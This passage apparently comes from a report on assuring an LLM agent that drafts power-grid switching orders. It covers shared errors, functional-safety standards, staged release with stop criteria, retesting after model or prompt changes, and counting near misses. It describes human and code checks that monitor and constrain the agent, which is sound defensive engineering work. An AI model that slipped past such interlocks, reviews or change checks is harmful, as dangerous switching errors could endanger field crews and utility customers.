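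Demonstrating a rate of 1 in 2,000 directly would take about 6,000 signed orders without a dangerous error, so the safety case has to rely on separate tests of the agent, the code and the reviewers. Multiplying the results of these tests is valid only if the errors are independent. Suppose that one order in 1,000 relies on a diagram that omits a source of voltage, and that the agent, the code and the reviewers all use this diagram. All of them will pass the order, so this fault alone puts a dangerous error in 1 in 1,000 signed orders, five times the 1 in 5,000 above. An engineer who knows the substation might have remembered the missing source. Regular site surveys would reduce doubt about such shared errors more than further tests of the agent would.

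The safety case also covers only the steps before a switching order is signed, so the utility's existing rules for carrying out orders need their own evidence. In Arizona in 2011, a technician skipped a step that the order correctly included, so a perfect drafting agent would not have prevented the blackout that followed.

### What functional-safety standards can supply

Functional safety engineering deals with equipment that must work correctly to prevent harm, such as an emergency shutdown system. Its main general standard, IEC 61508, distinguishes random failures, such as a worn-out relay, from systematic failures, such as a mistake in a program. Engineers can estimate the rate of random failures from field data. They control systematic failures by specifying what the equipment must do, designing it to match and checking each stage against the specification.

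This works for the code around an LLM. Engineers can specify that no earthing switch may close onto a live line, then write and thoroughly test a check for that rule. The standard also sets four levels of reliability for protective functions. For functions that rarely have to act, the lowest level requires fewer than one failure in ten demands. If the code checks in the safety case miss 10 percent of dangerous drafts, they fall just short of that level.

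The LLM itself does not fit this method, because engineers would need a complete specification to check it against, and nobody can specify the right output for every outage note and diagram it might receive. Test results do not replace that specification, because they may not hold for an unfamiliar substation or a new version of the model. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, has a separate class for AI technology that existing functional-safety standards cannot cover, and an LLM probably belongs in it.

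A utility should therefore assign the safety function to interlocks, rule checks and the crew's own test on site, and not count the LLM as a protection. The standards are useful for designing these barriers, keeping them independent of the agent and controlling changes to them. They are less useful for finding a rule that nobody wrote down, because code can meet its specification and still omit that rule. ISO 21448 addresses such gaps more directly, and Al-Refai and colleagues base their approach partly on it.

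They also call for a reusable assurance framework for agents across industries, similar to the graded certification that the aviation and car industries use. SAFERai.power's planned tiers could become a first version of this framework for utilities. Until then, a certificate for a vendor's management system or development process shows how the vendor works, but the utility still needs evidence about the agent it will run.

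### Release stages

The agent's role should expand only when evidence from the previous stage supports it. The first four stages below apply to the switching-order agent.

| Stage | What the agent does | Enter when | Stop when | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Drafts orders for past and invented jobs | Engineers have written down the hazards and the right answers | A dangerous draft passes the code checks | None needed |
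| Shadow | Drafts live jobs, but nobody uses the drafts | The agent and the checks have passed the offline tests | The log has gaps, or the agent works outside its conditions | Staff already write every order |
| Advice | Comments on orders that staff have written | Shadow operation has covered the busiest maintenance season | An engineer makes a correct order dangerous on its advice | Staff switch the comments off |
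| Drafting | Writes the first draft | Reviewers catch at least 75 percent of planted errors that pass the code checks | A signed order contains a dangerous error, or the catch rate falls below 75 percent | Staff write orders by hand |
| Approved execution | Sends single commands after approval | Step checks, safe stops and manual takeover have worked in a simulator | A command bypasses a check, or the grid does not respond as predicted | Operators take over from the present state |

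The switching-order agent should stay at the drafting stage. Approved execution suits a different job, such as making small changes to a generator's output, and that job needs its own safety case.

In the advice stage, the engineer writes the order and the agent looks for a missing isolation point or a wrong identifier. If the agent misses an error, the order is no worse than it would have been without the agent, provided that the engineer and the reviewer check as carefully as before. The utility can test whether they do by planting errors at this stage too. A utility might reasonably stop at this stage, since the agent acts as an extra check on staff and staff stay in practice.

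After a stop, the agent should go back to shadow operation until engineers have found the cause and repeated the tests. Someone who is not responsible for the project's budget or schedule should decide when it can leave shadow operation, because a manager who has promised savings by a deadline may be too quick to dismiss an error as a one-off.

A utility can return to manual work only if enough people can still do it. Suppose it prepares 40 switching orders a week, and each takes 90 minutes to write by hand, for a total of 60 hours. With the agent, each order needs only 30 minutes of review, so the utility cuts staff time to 25 hours a week. If the agent then stops working, staff can write only 16 of the 40 orders each week. The other 24 jobs have to wait, and managers will be under pressure to switch the agent back on. The utility should keep trained people it can call on, have them write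 some orders by hand every week, and decide in advance which maintenance can wait.

### Retesting after a change

Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* points out that a vendor's model update can alter how an AI tool behaves without affecting the baseline that CIP-010 requires. The baseline records items such as the operating system, installed software and open network ports. If the LLM runs on the vendor's computers, these can all stay the same while the agent's drafts change. A utility can therefore comply with CIP-010 and still miss the change, so it needs an additional procedure.

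| What changes | Minimum retest before further use |
|---|---|
| The LLM or its settings | All offline tests, then a new shadow period |
| The prompt, examples or saved lessons | All offline tests |
| A tool or the format of its results | Every sequence that uses the tool, including planted faults |
| The step-check rules | A library of known dangerous and safe drafts |
| Routine data in the network model | Automatic checks, and sample drafts for the affected substation |
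| A new substation or naming system | All offline tests for that area; staff write its orders until the agent passes |

The network model needs two rows because it can change every day. A full test after every update would be impractical, and staff would soon ignore a rule that required it. But a routine update can introduce a serious error, such as swapping the names of two lines, so the affected substation needs a quick test. MOD-033-3, a NERC standard on model validation that took effect in April 2026, concerns planning models, so complying with it does not show whether today's switching diagram is right.

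Software can enforce much of the table. Before each job, it compares the digital fingerprints of the prompt, tool definitions and check rules with an approved list, and blocks the agent from starting if any differ. This works less well for a hosted LLM, because the vendor may change the model without changing its name, so the utility should also run a few fixed test jobs every morning. A different isolation point in the results is a reason to stop, but different wording means little because LLM output varies.

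The vendor contract has to allow time for this work. If a full retest takes six weeks, 30 days' notice of a new model is not enough. The vendor may also withdraw the old model before the new one has passed, and staff must then write the orders by hand. European utilities have another reason to record changes, because if a high-risk system is already in service when the EU AI Act's duties start, the Act generally covers it only if its design later changes significantly.

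### Counting errors that did no harm

Mandatory incident reporting is mostly triggered by consequences. NERC's standard EOP-004, for example, covers events such as a large loss of customer demand or of the ability to monitor the grid. If an agent's draft isolates the wrong line and a reviewer corrects it, nobody has to report the error. The same error may reach the field next month if a different reviewer misses it.

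A utility should count an intermediate error as a near miss if it could have caused harm in other circumstances, even when the final order was right. Each report should state which step went wrong, what caught the error and which barriers were left. An error the first code check caught is less worrying than one the crew found when they tested the line.

Staff are too busy to report every correction, so software should compare each draft with the signed order and list the differences. An engineer then marks each difference as dangerous, harmless or a matter of style. This comparison misses errors that the agent corrected itself, but the evidence log can reveal those. It also misses errors that nobody noticed, and an independent review of a random sample of signed orders can find some of them.

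When code and people check the same drafts separately, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many errors both missed. If code finds a errors, reviewers find b, and c of these are the same, the estimated total is

N ≈ ab / c

For example, if code finds 40 dangerous errors, reviewers find 30, and 24 are on both lists, the estimated total is 50. Together they found 46, so both probably missed about four. For this estimate, the reviewers must search without seeing the code's results. If both tend to miss the same errors, for instance because they use the same diagram, the true total is higher than the estimate.

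The utility should report near misses per 100 drafts and keep the definition fixed, because a narrower definition would lower the count by itself, as probably happened with NERC's count of EMS failures. Managers should not set a target for fewer reports or punish the person who signed a wrong draft, because staff would soon stop marking errors as dangerous. A rise in reports may mean that reviewers are paying more attention, but if they catch the same share of planted errors in tests as before and report more real ones, the agent has probably got worse.

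Utilities that use the same agent should also share these reports, because a fault in the LLM can affect all of them at once. The three products that SAFERai.power has announced do not include a shared reporting system. A simple system would need only the model version, the type of error, the step where it occurred and what caught it, so utilities could take part without revealing their network diagrams.
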